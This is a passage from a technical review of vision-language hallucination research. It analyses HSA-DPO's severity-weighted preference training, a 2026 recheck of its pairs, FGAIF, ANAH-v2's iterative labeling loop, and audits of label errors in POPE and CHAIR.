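To make preference pairs, the researchers gave each new response and the detector's findings to LLaVA-1.6 (34B), which rewrote the response. They treated the rewrite as the better response and the original as the worse one. The main experiment used about 8,000 pairs, only about a third more than the 6,000 responses that GPT-4 and GPT-4V had labeled. But once the researchers had the detector, they could make more pairs without paying for a proprietary model.

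If the detector misses that the cups are on the wrong side of the kettle, "left" will probably appear in both versions in the pair, and the model learns nothing about that error. If the detector wrongly flags "gray", the rewriter may remove or change the cat's color, and training then discourages a true detail.

HSA-DPO changes the DPO loss by multiplying the worse response's score by its severity:

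$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - S\,s_l)\big)\big], \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

Here *s_w* and *s_l* are the same scores as in ordinary DPO, *T* is the number of sentences in the worse response, and *h_j* is the severity of sentence *j*, with 0 for an accurate sentence. If the detector rates the kitchen caption's two sentences 1 and 2, *S* is 1.5. With *s_w* at 2, *s_l* at −3 and β at 0.1, the loss is 0.42, compared with 0.47 for ordinary DPO. Each training step pushes the original caption's score down 1.5 times as hard as it pushes the corrected caption's score up.

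Averaging over sentences weakens the intended effect. If one sentence in an eight-sentence description invents a central object and the rest are accurate, *S* is 3/8, so training pushes the description down less than ordinary DPO would at the same point. A two-sentence caption with a slightly wrong color in each sentence has an *S* of 1. In the preprint's version, severity runs from 1 to 4 and longer segments count more, so the weight can't fall below 1.

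The weight also affects words that both responses share. Both kitchen captions begin "A gray cat sits beside a". In ordinary DPO, any change in the probability of these words cancels out. When *S* is 1.5, it doesn't cancel, and the model can lower the loss by making this correct opening less likely.

### What the detector contributed

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 (13B) on the pairs and measured its hallucinations on AMBER and Object HalBench. According to *Image Tokens Matter* (2025), Object HalBench uses 300 COCO photographs and calculates CHAIR_s over whole responses, excluding any that mention no COCO object.

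| Training of LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 22.6% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 3.2% | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| Same pairs, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 3.6% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 20.3% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Whole-response feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 8.9% | 27.3% | 53.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the detector. When LLaVA-1.6 rewrote responses without the detector's findings, CHAIR_s fell only from 46.3% to 42.1%, whereas the full method reduced it to 5.3%. LLaVA-1.6 could apparently correct errors that the detector had located, but could not reliably find them itself. That fits its result on MFHaluBench, where it wrongly flagged 65 of the 69 accurate segments.

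Severity weighting added little, since the drop from 6.7% to 5.3% is about four responses out of 300. The drop was larger, from 14.3% to 11.0%, for Qwen-VL-Chat, which the team trained on pairs made from its own responses.

The reductions given in the abstract don't match these results. According to the abstract, HSA-DPO lowered CHAIR_s on Object HalBench by 76.3% and the hallucination rate on AMBER by 36.1%. In the results table, CHAIR_s falls from 46.3% to 5.3%, a reduction of 89%, and AMBER's Hal falls from 36.4% to 13.4%, a reduction of 63%. The table's figures are the ones to cite. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025. The 36.1% may be 63.1% with two digits swapped, but a swap doesn't explain the 76.3%.

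Some of the reduction came from shorter, less complete responses. Cover fell by 3.7 points, and in a separate comparison the average length of LLaVA's responses fell by 19%. These changes are too small to explain an 89% drop in CHAIR_s. The Qwen-VL-Chat results are cleaner evidence, because CHAIR_s fell from 36.0% to 11.0% while Cover fell by less than a point.

After training, LLaVA mentioned fewer nonexistent objects in its descriptions but more often said yes when asked about one. On POPE's adversarial questions, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with objects in the image, its F1 rose from 84.5 to 84.9, but its precision fell from 91.0% to 80.2%. These figures imply that it wrongly said yes for about 22% of the absent objects, up from 8% before training. Qwen-VL-Chat's rate fell from 18% to 14%.

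#### Weak gains on relations

HSA-DPO improved LLaVA's F1 on all six of AMBER's question types, but it helped least with relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs contained few relation errors and that such errors are harder to correct than invented objects.

Labeling mistakes may explain the shortage of relation errors. In RLHF-V, 20.3% of people's corrections concerned positions, so relation errors of this kind were common in at least one model's responses. HSA-DPO's detector identified only 9 of 19 relation errors as relation errors. If it missed some of the others or described them wrongly to the rewriter, the finished pairs would contain fewer useful examples of relation errors than the original responses.

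### The 2026 recheck

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals used two newer AI models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, to check all 8,386 publicly released HSA-DPO pairs. Each model received the photograph, the question, both responses and the original hallucination labels. It then judged whether the rewritten response was clearly more accurate, kept the essential correct content and introduced no important new error. A pair passed if either model approved it.

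The judges rejected 568 pairs, or 6.8%. The researchers then added two worked examples to the prompt and reran the check. In one example, the rewritten caption removes an invented dog and the color of an umbrella, so the judges should approve it. In the other, the rewritten caption replaces an invented bicycle with a motorcycle that is also invented, so they should reject it. With these examples, the judges rejected 1,254 pairs, or 15.0%.

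Two short examples without images therefore more than doubled the number of rejections. Neither percentage can be taken as the error rate of the pairs, because the judges' own error rates are unknown, and people would have to check a sample to estimate them. The filter was also lenient, since it removed a pair only if both judges rejected it.

The original labels in the prompt could also have influenced the judges. If HSA-DPO's detector had wrongly flagged "gray" and the rewriter had deleted it, the judges would have seen a label that marked the cat's color as a hallucination and a caption that no longer mentioned it. A judge that accepted the label would have approved the pair. The recheck was therefore probably better at finding new errors in the rewritten text than at finding accurate statements that the detector had flagged.

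#### Repairing the rejected pairs

The researchers tried to save rejected pairs by having LLaVA-1.5 (7B) rewrite the better response again. The model received the photograph, both responses, the original labels and the judges' reasons. The worse response and its severity stayed the same. GPT-4.1-mini then judged each repaired pair by the same criteria, and only the pairs it approved went back into the training set.

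| Judges' prompt | Rejected | Repaired | Repairs approved | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 568 | 473 | 244 | 8,062 |
| Two examples | 1,254 | 1,063 | 746 | 7,874 |

GPT-4.1-mini approved 52% of the repairs without the examples and 70% with them. The longer prompt may have led the first judges to reject pairs that were easier to fix, or it may have made GPT-4.1-mini more lenient. The researchers added the examples at both stages, so the results can't separate these explanations.

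The repair model was also much smaller than the 34-billion-parameter model that had written the rejected versions. The researchers then trained the repair model itself on the pairs, so some of its mistakes may have entered the responses it was supposed to learn from.

#### Training on the checked pairs

Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 (7B) on the original pairs and on both checked sets.

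| Training of LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.7% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Original pairs, standard DPO | 37.7% | 12.0% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| Original pairs, HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 11.7% | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| Judged pairs, no examples | 36.0% | 10.4% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Judged pairs, two examples | 40.3% | 12.8% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

All four training runs reduced hallucination in descriptions, but checking the pairs had no clear benefit. The first judged set gave the lowest CHAIR_s, and the second, with three times as many approved repairs, gave the highest of the four. If all 300 responses counted, 113 contained an invented object after standard DPO, compared with 108 and 121 after training on the judged sets. Chance could explain these differences, since each CHAIR_s score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. On AMBER,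 the models trained on the judged sets had slightly higher hallucination rates than the one trained on the original pairs.

Large differences were unlikely because most of the training data stayed the same. Removal and repair together affected 7% of the pairs in the first judged set and 15% in the second.

The judged runs also used a different loss. Instead of multiplying *s_l* by the severity, the researchers subtracted a margin from the difference between the scores:

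$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l - 0.5\,S/3)\big)\big]$$

With β at 0.1 and the highest severity, 3, the margin changes the input to σ by only 0.05. At the start of training, this makes the update 2.5% larger than in standard DPO. This probably had little effect, so any real difference between the judged runs and standard DPO would more likely come from the pairs.

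The recheck can't show whether it did. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between runs. The judged sets differ from the original in filtering, repairs, loss and size, and the smaller sets also had slightly fewer training steps. A test of filtering alone would remove the rejected pairs, keep the loss and number of steps the same, and repeat the training several times. A second test that removed the same number of pairs at random would show whether the judges had chosen the right ones.

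No person checked the judges' decisions either. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) similarly relied on an AI check, using GPT-4o to compare original and corrected responses in 500 preference pairs that other AI models had helped build. GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the corrected responses, which the paper treats as confirmation that the pairs are reliable. But a corrected response can be better than the original and still contain errors.

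#### A smaller effect than in the original paper

With HSA-DPO's own loss and the released pairs, CHAIR_s fell by 28% in the recheck, compared with 89% in the original paper. The tests may differ, since the two studies report different CHAIR_i scores for their untrained models (15.7% and 22.6%). But on AMBER the untrained models scored almost the same (35.9% and 36.4%), while the trained models scored 25.1% and 13.4%.

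Differences in training could explain the gap. Xiao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with two passes through the pairs, while Alqahtani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one pass and about half as many steps. The pairs were also built from the larger model's mistakes, which may not match the smaller model's as well. The recheck supports the claim that these AI-labeled pairs reduce invented objects, but a developer who uses them on another model shouldn't expect an 89% reduction.

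The results on POPE also differed. In the recheck, HSA-DPO raised LLaVA's precision on the adversarial questions from 89.9% to 90.7% and lowered its F1 from 84.2 to 83.9. Unlike the larger model, the smaller one did not become more likely to say that absent objects were present.

### FGAIF: labels without human annotations

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, labeled hallucinations without human annotations. They had LLaVA (7B) describe 3,500 COCO photographs, and ChatGPT split each part of a sentence into simple claims about objects, attributes and relations. For "A gray cat sits beside a red kettle", these would include "There is a cat", "The kettle is red" and "The cat is beside the kettle". LLaVA-1.5 then checked each claim against the photograph. Each part of a sentence got a hallucination label for a given type if any of its claims of that type failed.

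Jing and Du argue that LLaVA-1.5 can check descriptions despite its own hallucinations, because short answers about single claims are less prone to error than long descriptions. That is reasonable, but the chance of a false label grows with the number of objects checked. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 misses about 21% of the objects that are present. At that rate, part of a sentence that correctly mentions three objects would have a 51% chance of being labeled a hallucination. The real rate is probably lower, because LLaVA-1.5 should more easily recognize objects that a similar model mentioned.

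Three reward models, one for each type of error, were trained on the labels. The models' scores then guided reinforcement learning on 14,000 more examples, with a reward at the end of each part of a sentence. On MMHal-Bench, 36% of the trained model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 76% for the original LLaVA and 68% for LLaVA-RLHF (7B), which was trained on human preferences.

Only part of that improvement came from the AI labels. A version without the reinforcement learning had a rate of 67%, so the labels account for the drop from 67% to 36%. On CHAIR_i, they account for a smaller share of the improvement. The original LLaVA scored 9.1%, the version without reinforcement learning 4.8% and the full method 3.9%. The full method's responses were less than a third as long as the original LLaVA's, which makes a low CHAIR_i easier to achieve.

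Separate reward models for objects, attributes and relations reduced hallucinations more than a single one. When Jing and Du trained one reward model on AI labels for whole responses, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 60%. When they used separate models but left one out, the rate was 56% without the object model, 45% without the attribute model and 44% without the relation model.

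## ANAH-v2: repeated labeling and retraining from a human seed

*ANAH-v2* deals with text answers to factual questions, not with images, but it is useful here because it documents how a dataset grew over several rounds from one human-reviewed set. Most of the projects described so far trained a labeler once and then used it, but Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) retrained theirs after every round of labeling and reported its accuracy each time.

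### The human-reviewed seed

The anchor, which Gu and colleagues call the seed, came from *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by an overlapping team. The project collected about 4,400 answers in English and Chinese to questions on 800 topics. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the answers with a reference document in its prompt, and an early InternLM model wrote the others without one. Each sentence in the answers has one of four labels, based on the reference document.

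| Label | Meaning | Example from an answer about Omar Khayyam |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | The document supports the sentence | He was a mathematician and poet |
| Contradictory | The document conflicts with the sentence | A wrong title for one of his geometry books |
| Unverifiable | The document has no evidence for the sentence | He helped develop the decimal system |
| No fact | The sentence has nothing to check | "I hope my reply is helpful" |

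Labeling one answer typically took a person 20 minutes, so the researchers had GPT-4 draft the labels, along with the supporting passages and corrections. Undergraduates then corrected the drafts, and experienced annotators reviewed the results. Finally, language-processing experts accepted 85% of the results and sent the rest back.

### How the loop works

1. Gu and colleagues trained InternLM2-7B, an open language model, on the seed. For each sentence, it checks whether there is a fact to verify, extracts relevant passages from the document, and chooses a label.
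2. They collected new answers to the same questions from 13 more open models. The labeler judged each sentence 32 times with random sampling, and the most common label won.
3. They trained a second labeler on the seed and the new labels together.
4. The second labeler judged answers about new topics in the same way, and they trained a third labeler on everything.

| Labeler | Topics | Labeled sentences | Accuracy on the test |
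|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 12,188 | 84.85% |
| Second | 800 | 209,241 | 88.18% |
| Third | 3,172 | 822,520 | 89.55% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 86.97% |

The 12,188 figure covers all of ANAH, including its test sentences, so the first labeler trained on somewhat fewer. Only 1.5% of the labels in the final set came from the human-reviewed seed. The labelers' percentages are all consistent with a test of 660 sentences. If the test was that size, the third labeler got 31 more sentences right than the first and about 17 more than GPT-4.

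The computing cost $4,128. Gu and colleagues estimate that labeling the same 196,930 answers with GPT-4 and human reviewers would have cost $177,237 and taken 65,643 hours, or 90 cents and 20 minutes per answer. The 90 cents seems too low to cover wages, because ANAH's annotators earned 300 yuan a day, which is about $1.70 for 20 minutes of an eight-hour day.

### What expectation-maximization does not guarantee

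Gu and colleagues describe the loop as a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Here the unknowns are the correct labels for the new sentences and the best settings for the labeler. The method alternates between an expectation step, which estimates the labels with the current labeler, and a maximization step, which adjusts the labeler to make those labels as probable as possible.

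In the textbook version, the model fits the data at least as well after each round as it did before. The process can still settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the starting point affects which solution it reaches. Gu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

ANAH-v2 also departs from the textbook version in three ways. It adds sentences each round instead of working on a fixed dataset, keeps only the winning label instead of the probabilities of all the alternatives, and combines new labels with old ones instead of estimating every unknown label again. The textbook guarantee therefore doesn't clearly apply, so the evidence that the loop works has to come from the experiments.

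A labeler can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are wrong. If an image labeler regularly confused left and right, it would mislabel the position of the cups in the kitchen caption and make similar mistakes in many others. The next labeler could then learn to reproduce those errors exactly.

### What voting and retraining contributed

Gu and colleagues tested voting both when labeling the training data and when measuring accuracy.

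| Labeler | Training labels | Accuracy, one judgment | Accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Seed | 81.67% | 84.85% |
| Second | Seed and single judgments | 83.94% | 84.24% |
| Second | Seed and votes | 85.15% | 88.18% |
| Third | Seed and single judgments | 86.67% | 88.18% |
| Third | Seed and votes | 88.03% | 89.55% |

For the third labeler, voting on the training labels added 1.4 points, and voting during the test added another 1.5. GPT-4 presumably judged each sentence once, so it is fairer to compare its 86.97% with the labeler's 88.03% without voting during the test, a difference of about seven sentences.

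Voting also explains most of the first labeler's gain over a 20-billion-parameter labeler that Ji and colleagues had trained on the same seed. The first labeler scored 84.85%, and the earlier one scored 81.01%. Gu and colleagues credit the gain to their three-step format, but without voting their labeler scored only 81.67%.

Retraining the labeler between rounds also improved accuracy. When the first labeler labeled all the new data, the final accuracy was 86.36% instead of 89.55%. That is lower than the second labeler's 88.18%, which required only a quarter as many sentences, so adding 613,000 sentences labeled by the weaker labeler seems to have reduced accuracy. However, this result may contain a copying error, because its two text-similarity scores are identical to those of a different run in the voting test.

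In another comparison, the researchers continued training the second labeler on only the newest labels, instead of training again on everything, and its accuracy was 86.52%. Keeping the human seed labels in the training data may have helped, but training on everything also kept the older machine labels, and no experiment separates the two effects.

If the labelers were as accurate on new sentences as on the test, about 100,000 of the 810,000 machine labels were wrong by the test's standard. The third labeler was slightly more accurate than the labels it was trained on, which were about 87% correct. This is possible because training, like voting, averages out some of the random mistakes.

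### GPT-4's drafts in the seed and the test

GPT-4's score of 86.97% comes from ANAH. ANAH also reports this number as the rate at which GPT-4's draft labels matched the final human-reviewed ones, which is in effect the share of drafts that the annotators left unchanged. Agreement was 90% for sentences without hallucinations, 84% for contradictory ones, 76% for unverifiable ones and 29% for sentences with no fact.

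Annotators therefore overruled GPT-4 on about one sentence in eight. But Gu and colleagues write that people tended to leave the drafts unchanged, and they say this is why GPT-4's supporting passages matched the reference passages more closely than their own labeler's did (86.3 against 69.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared text). They prefer label accuracy as their main measure, but GPT-4 drafted the labels too, so accuracy also favors GPT-4.

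Any GPT-4 mistake that the reviewers missed entered the seed as a human-approved label. Such mistakes probably follow patterns. For English answers, GPT-4 received excerpts of about 400 tokens, so it could label a true sentence unverifiable because the evidence was elsewhere in the document. The team retried these sentences with excerpts six times as long and had people handle the rest. A reviewer who trusted the draft might still not have searched the whole document. The first labeler would then learn the mistake and repeat it in the new data.

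The test would not reveal this, because its labels came from the same process. If 4% of the test labels are missed mistakes, a perfect labeler would score 96%, and a labeler that had learned GPT-4's habits could score higher. Accuracy could rise in every round while these mistakes remained.

The comparison with GPT-4 is hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4 lost points only where a person had overruled it, so any mistake the reviewer missed counted as correct. ANAH-v2 had trained on other labels from the same annotators, so it could learn both the missed mistakes and the usual corrections. The result shows that ANAH-v2 predicts the reviewed labels better than GPT-4's drafts did, but not that it makes fewer real mistakes. The two scores may also come from different sentences, since ANAH's published error counts cover 1,563 test sentences.

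Gu and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the drafts by having another model, InternLM2-7B-Chat, check whether the documents supported the extracted passages. The third labeler scored 86.4 and GPT-4 scored 84.4. But InternLM2-7B-Chat is closely related to the labeler, and it checked only the passages, not the labels.

A better check would have people label some test sentences without seeing draft labels. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which also concerns text, two native speakers per language compared original and edited outputs without seeing the hallucination labels. Any project that shows annotators machine-made labels to save time, as TLDR did, would benefit from the same precaution.

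#### Familiar topics and outside tests

The test may also have become easier after the first round. Gu and colleagues say they kept the test sentences out of the first round of training, but the second round added new answers on all 800 of ANAH's topics, including the test topics. In ANAH, a 7-billion-parameter labeler scored 81.4% on new questions about topics from its training data and 78.4% on entirely new topics. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from the first labeler to the second.

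Tests from other sources avoid both problems.

| Test | GPT-4 | First labeler | Second labeler | Third labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (English) | 65.05% | 79.85% | 81.24% | 81.54% |
| HalluQA (Chinese) | 62.81% | 91.74% | 92.63% | 94.44% |

The third labeler beat the first by 1.7 and 2.7 points, compared with 4.7 on ANAH. These results are the best evidence that the loop improved the labeler, though by less than the main test suggests. The lead over GPT-4 is much larger here, but GPT-4's HaluEval score comes from another paper, which may have used a different setup.

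The labels were also useful for choosing answers. InternLM2-7B wrote 36 answers to each HaluEval question, and the labeler picked the one with the smallest share of hallucinated sentences. This raised the answers' score for agreement with the known facts from 25.0 to 37.0.

### Why voting keeps consistent mistakes

All 32 votes come from the same labeler. Suppose it chooses between two labels for a given sentence. If it picks the wrong label 30% of the time, that label wins the vote only about 1% of the time. If it picks the wrong label 70% of the time, that label wins about 99% of the time.

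Voting removes mistakes that the labeler makes occasionally and reinforces those it makes most of the time. If a blue kettle is in shadow and an image labeler therefore accepts "a red kettle" in 70% of its judgments, a single judgment would still be correct 30% of the time. After voting, nearly every label for that claim is wrong, and the next labeler learns the mistake from more consistent examples.

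Agreement between successive labelers is weak evidence for the same reason. The labelers share a seed, so they would also agree on mistakes learned from it. Gu and colleagues used all three to estimate how often various language models hallucinate, and they treat the similar rankings as confirmation that the method is reliable. But the estimated rates changed considerably. For DeepSeek-67B answering without reference documents, the rate was 34% with the first labeler and 47% with the third.

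Votes from different models can help more than repeated votes from one model, because different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used four models to mark errors in written solutions to math problems. Its method, TokenHD, averages several judgments from each model and then combines the results across models. Min and colleagues note that repeated judgments from one model reduce variance but leave the labels dependent on that model's abilities and preferences.

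Giving all four models equal weight produced labels with an F1 of 60.2, and fitting the weights to a small validation set raised it to 78.2. But GPT-5 and o3 labeled both the validation set and the test set, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with those two models. People rated a sample of the test labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, but they checked existing labels with help from Gemini-3.1-Pro.

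*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* applies the idea to images by fine-tuning its judges on different samples of human-labeled data, so that their mistakes overlap less. This would not remove a mistake that the annotators made throughout the data.

### Repeated labeling for images

TokenHD labels its data in a single round, with no human seed and no images. Its improvement slowed sharply after about half of the training set, which suggests that more data of the same kind would add little.

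In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with images, but they also label only once. Gemini-3-Pro marked errors in incorrect responses and inserted errors into correct ones, producing 28,399 labeled samples. They then trained two detectors on these samples. In the four rounds of their experiments, a model revises its answers using the detector's feedback, but nobody relabels the data or retrains the detector.

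HalluScope's larger detector still outperformed Gemini-3-Pro on MHALO, a benchmark for locating hallucinated text, with an average F1 of 64.0 against 58.6. Most of the advantage came from geometry and mathematics. On the benchmark's M-HalDetect descriptions, the detector scored slightly lower than Gemini-3-Pro, 47.2 against 48.4.

Three people checked Gemini's labels on 100 items from HalluScope's own test set. Individually, they judged the labels correct on 76% to 80% of the items, and at least two of the three approved the labels on 86%. They too were judging labels a model had already written, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

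Other multimodal projects repeat the cycle, but without human hallucination labels. In *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025), a vision-language model generates instructions and answers for unlabeled images, trains on them together with a seed set of ordinary instruction-following examples, and starts again with new images.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) is closer to ANAH-v2 because it retrains a judge. The judge, an 11-billion-parameter model, trains on reasoning generated in each round. By the fourth round, its score on the hallucination part of a reward-model benchmark had risen from 0.304 to 0.514, about level with MM-RLHF's human-trained reward model on what appears to be the same test. If each question offers two responses, as is usual in such benchmarks, 0.514 is close to guessing. The researchers also used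 benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, which may make the final scores slightly too high.

None of these projects repeats ANAH-v2's full loop on images, which would mean starting with human-reviewed hallucination labels and training a new labeler in each round. The loop could work less well on images than on text. ANAH-v2's labeler compares a sentence with a document, while an image labeler has to interpret the picture and may misread the same details in every round.

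### Phase-wise self-reward: labels without people

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* uses no human labels. A vision-language model describes photographs, some of them blurred with random noise, and some of its prompts encourage it to add plausible details. A program splits the descriptions into phrases, and the same model checks every detail in each phrase against the clean photograph.

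A small reward model is trained in a single round on about 400,000 accepted and 40,000 rejected phrases. Training gives more weight to phrases the original model was confident about. Like voting, this reduces the influence of unstable judgments but does not remove confident mistakes.

On 3,407 samples, the model's labels agreed with AMBER's automatic evaluation tool 87.4% of the time. The reward model was 72.0% accurate on M-HalDetect. The sentence model that Gunjal and colleagues trained on that dataset's human labels was 79.2% accurate, but the two tests may divide the text differently.

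The reward model scores each phrase as the vision-language model writes, rather than creating a training set for it. A low score triggers a search for a better phrase. On AMBER, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR from 7.8% to 3.9%, but also lowered Cover from 51.0% to 48.2%. The correction slows every new response, which takes about four times as long as with M3ID, another method that intervenes during writing.

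## Errors found in human reference labels

Human labels can be wrong even when annotators see no machine drafts, and audits of several datasets have measured how often and why.

### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE's answer to a question is "yes" if COCO's annotators marked the object in the photograph and "no" if they did not. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated the 500 photographs used in the most common version of the test. Two people agreed on a new answer to each question, or labeled it ambiguous if they could not decide whether the object was there.

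| Questions | POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects marked in COCO | yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Unmarked objects, chosen at random | no | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Unmarked objects that are common in the dataset | no | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Unmarked objects that often appear with the marked ones | no | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers came from COCO's annotators confusing similar or related things. They had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" answers came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases mostly come from unclear definitions. Some annotators seem to have counted a teddy bear as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car, and others did not.

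"No" labels are more reliable partly because a single photograph lacks most of COCO's 80 object types, so a "no" about a random type is nearly always right. A small audit in *PVFH-Bench* found the same imbalance in its labels, with 95.3% of "present" labels and 99.1% of "absent" labels valid.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows seven of them, with F1 averaged over the three versions of the test.

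| Model | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 | 2 | 94.1 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 89.3 | 7 | 89.8 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

The original labels favored models that tend to answer "yes". For example, a model lost a point for correctly answering "no" when asked whether the scooter was a motorcycle. The published counts imply that InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for at least 51 of the roughly 140 objects that COCO wrongly lists as present, while InternVL2.5-78B did so for at most 33. The corrected test also has fewer questions whose correct answer is "yes" than "no". This affects F1 but doesn't explain the reversal, because with equal numbers the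 26B model would score about 93.0 and the 78B model about 94.7.

Wrong "no" labels are rarer, but they matter a lot for strong models. Under the original labels, InternVL2.5-78B gave 112 false "yes" answers to questions about objects that often appear together. The change in its counts implies that 48 to 60 of these answers were about objects that Neuhaus and Hein found to be present or ambiguous. Fewer than 10% of the "no" labels for these questions were faulty, yet they accounted for about half of the model's apparent hallucinations. Anchors built from strong models' captions carry the same risk.

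The wrong "yes" labels also make models seem to miss more objects than they do. The share of present objects that LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) missed fell from 12.1% to 5.5% after the correction. The 21% miss rate for LLaVA-1.5, used earlier to estimate how often FGAIF's labels were wrong, is therefore probably too high.

### Mentions that are not claims

Even a perfect list of the objects in a photograph doesn't show which objects a caption claims are there, because a caption can mention an object without saying it is present. Hsu and colleagues call such mentions "non-assertive", as with "people" in "a bench for people to sit on", and divide them into four types. The last column gives the range of false-alarm rates for five trained detectors on captions by four newer models.

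| Type | Example | Share flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "possibly a spoon behind the kettle" | 56–88% |
| Depictive | "a calendar with a picture of a horse" | 41–77% |
| Purpose | "a chair for someone to sit on" | 33–76% |
| Negation | "No people are visible" | 1–71% |

CHAIR makes the same mistake because it matches only object names, not the rest of the sentence. It counts about half of all non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. Hsu and colleagues calculate that these miscounted mentions make up 28% to 37% of the objects CHAIR counts as hallucinated in the newer models' captions, but only about 2% for LLaVA-1.5, whose CHAIR results are therefore little affected. A developer could lower a newer model's CHAIR score just by training it to hedge less.

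#### How the experiment worked

Some of the object mentions that Hsu and colleagues labeled as hallucinated name objects that COCO's annotators missed. The 25,497 mentions came from captions that five models wrote for COCO photographs. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and judged whether the mention was a claim. A claimed object counted as correct if COCO's annotations marked it as present, and as hallucinated otherwise. Two people relabeled 250 mentions and on average agreed with GPT-4o on whether the mention was a claim in 90.9% of them. For mentions where they agreed on this, they also compared the type, and agreement was lowest for hedges, at 82.6%.

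The trained detectors are small classifiers that use the captioning model's internal signals. One of them, Lookback Lens, compares the model's attention to the prompt, including the image, with its attention to the text it has already written. Attention measures how strongly each earlier part of the input influences the next word.

For each captioning model, the researchers divided the photographs into three sets and kept all mentions of a photograph together, so that no detector was tested on a photograph it had trained on:

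- The fit set (53.3%) trained the detectors.
- The calibration set (13.3%) fixed the threshold above which a detector flags a mention. The researchers chose the score that 10% of the correct mentions exceeded. With 250 correct mentions, for example, the threshold would let the detector flag 25 of them.
- The held-out set (33.3%) provided the results, which the researchers averaged over three random divisions.

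Fixing the threshold this way gives every detector about the same false-alarm rate on ordinary objects, so a higher rate on non-assertive mentions shows that a detector has trouble with those mentions in particular. The five detectors flagged 18% to 52% of the non-assertive mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions and 48% to 80% of those in the newer models' captions. Lookback Lens could not tell non-assertive mentions from real hallucinations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, flagging 67% of the non-assertive mentions and 64% of the hallucinations.

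Wording seems to explain this more than position in the caption does. A detector that read the captions without the images still flagged 48% to 60% of the non-assertive mentions by newer models. Hallucinations and non-assertive mentions both tend to come late in captions, but when the researchers compared only mentions at matching positions, the trained detectors' rates changed by at most 3 points.

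Detectors that need no training flagged fewer of these mentions on average (31%) but had other weaknesses. SVAR, which measures attention to the image, flagged 97% to 100% of negations. This is expected because when a model writes "No people are visible", the image contains no people to attend to.

#### Changing the training labels

In these tests, the detectors had trained only on correct and hallucinated mentions. Hsu and colleagues then added non-assertive mentions to the training data, labeled as not hallucinated, and reset the thresholds the same way. They measured the amount added as a percentage of the hallucinations in the training data. They also tested the natural share, the rate at which non-assertive mentions occur in the model's own captions. This meant adding 20 examples for LLaVA-1.5 and 76 to 108 for the newer models.

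The table gives the results for Lookback Lens. The first number in each cell is the share of non-assertive mentions flagged, and the second is the share of real hallucinations caught.

| Captions from | None added | Natural share | 10% | 30% | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40% / 54% | 17% / 54% | 4% / 52% | 2% / 50% | 1% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% / 64% | 32% / 58% | 31% / 58% | 15% / 56% | 7% / 51% |
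| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66% / 64% | 31% / 64% | 31% / 64% | 15% / 59% | 5% / 52% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% / 55% | 37% / 54% | 38% / 54% | 15% / 49% | 9% / 47% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 80% / 71% | 38% / 68% | 39% / 67% | 17% / 64% | 7% / 61% |

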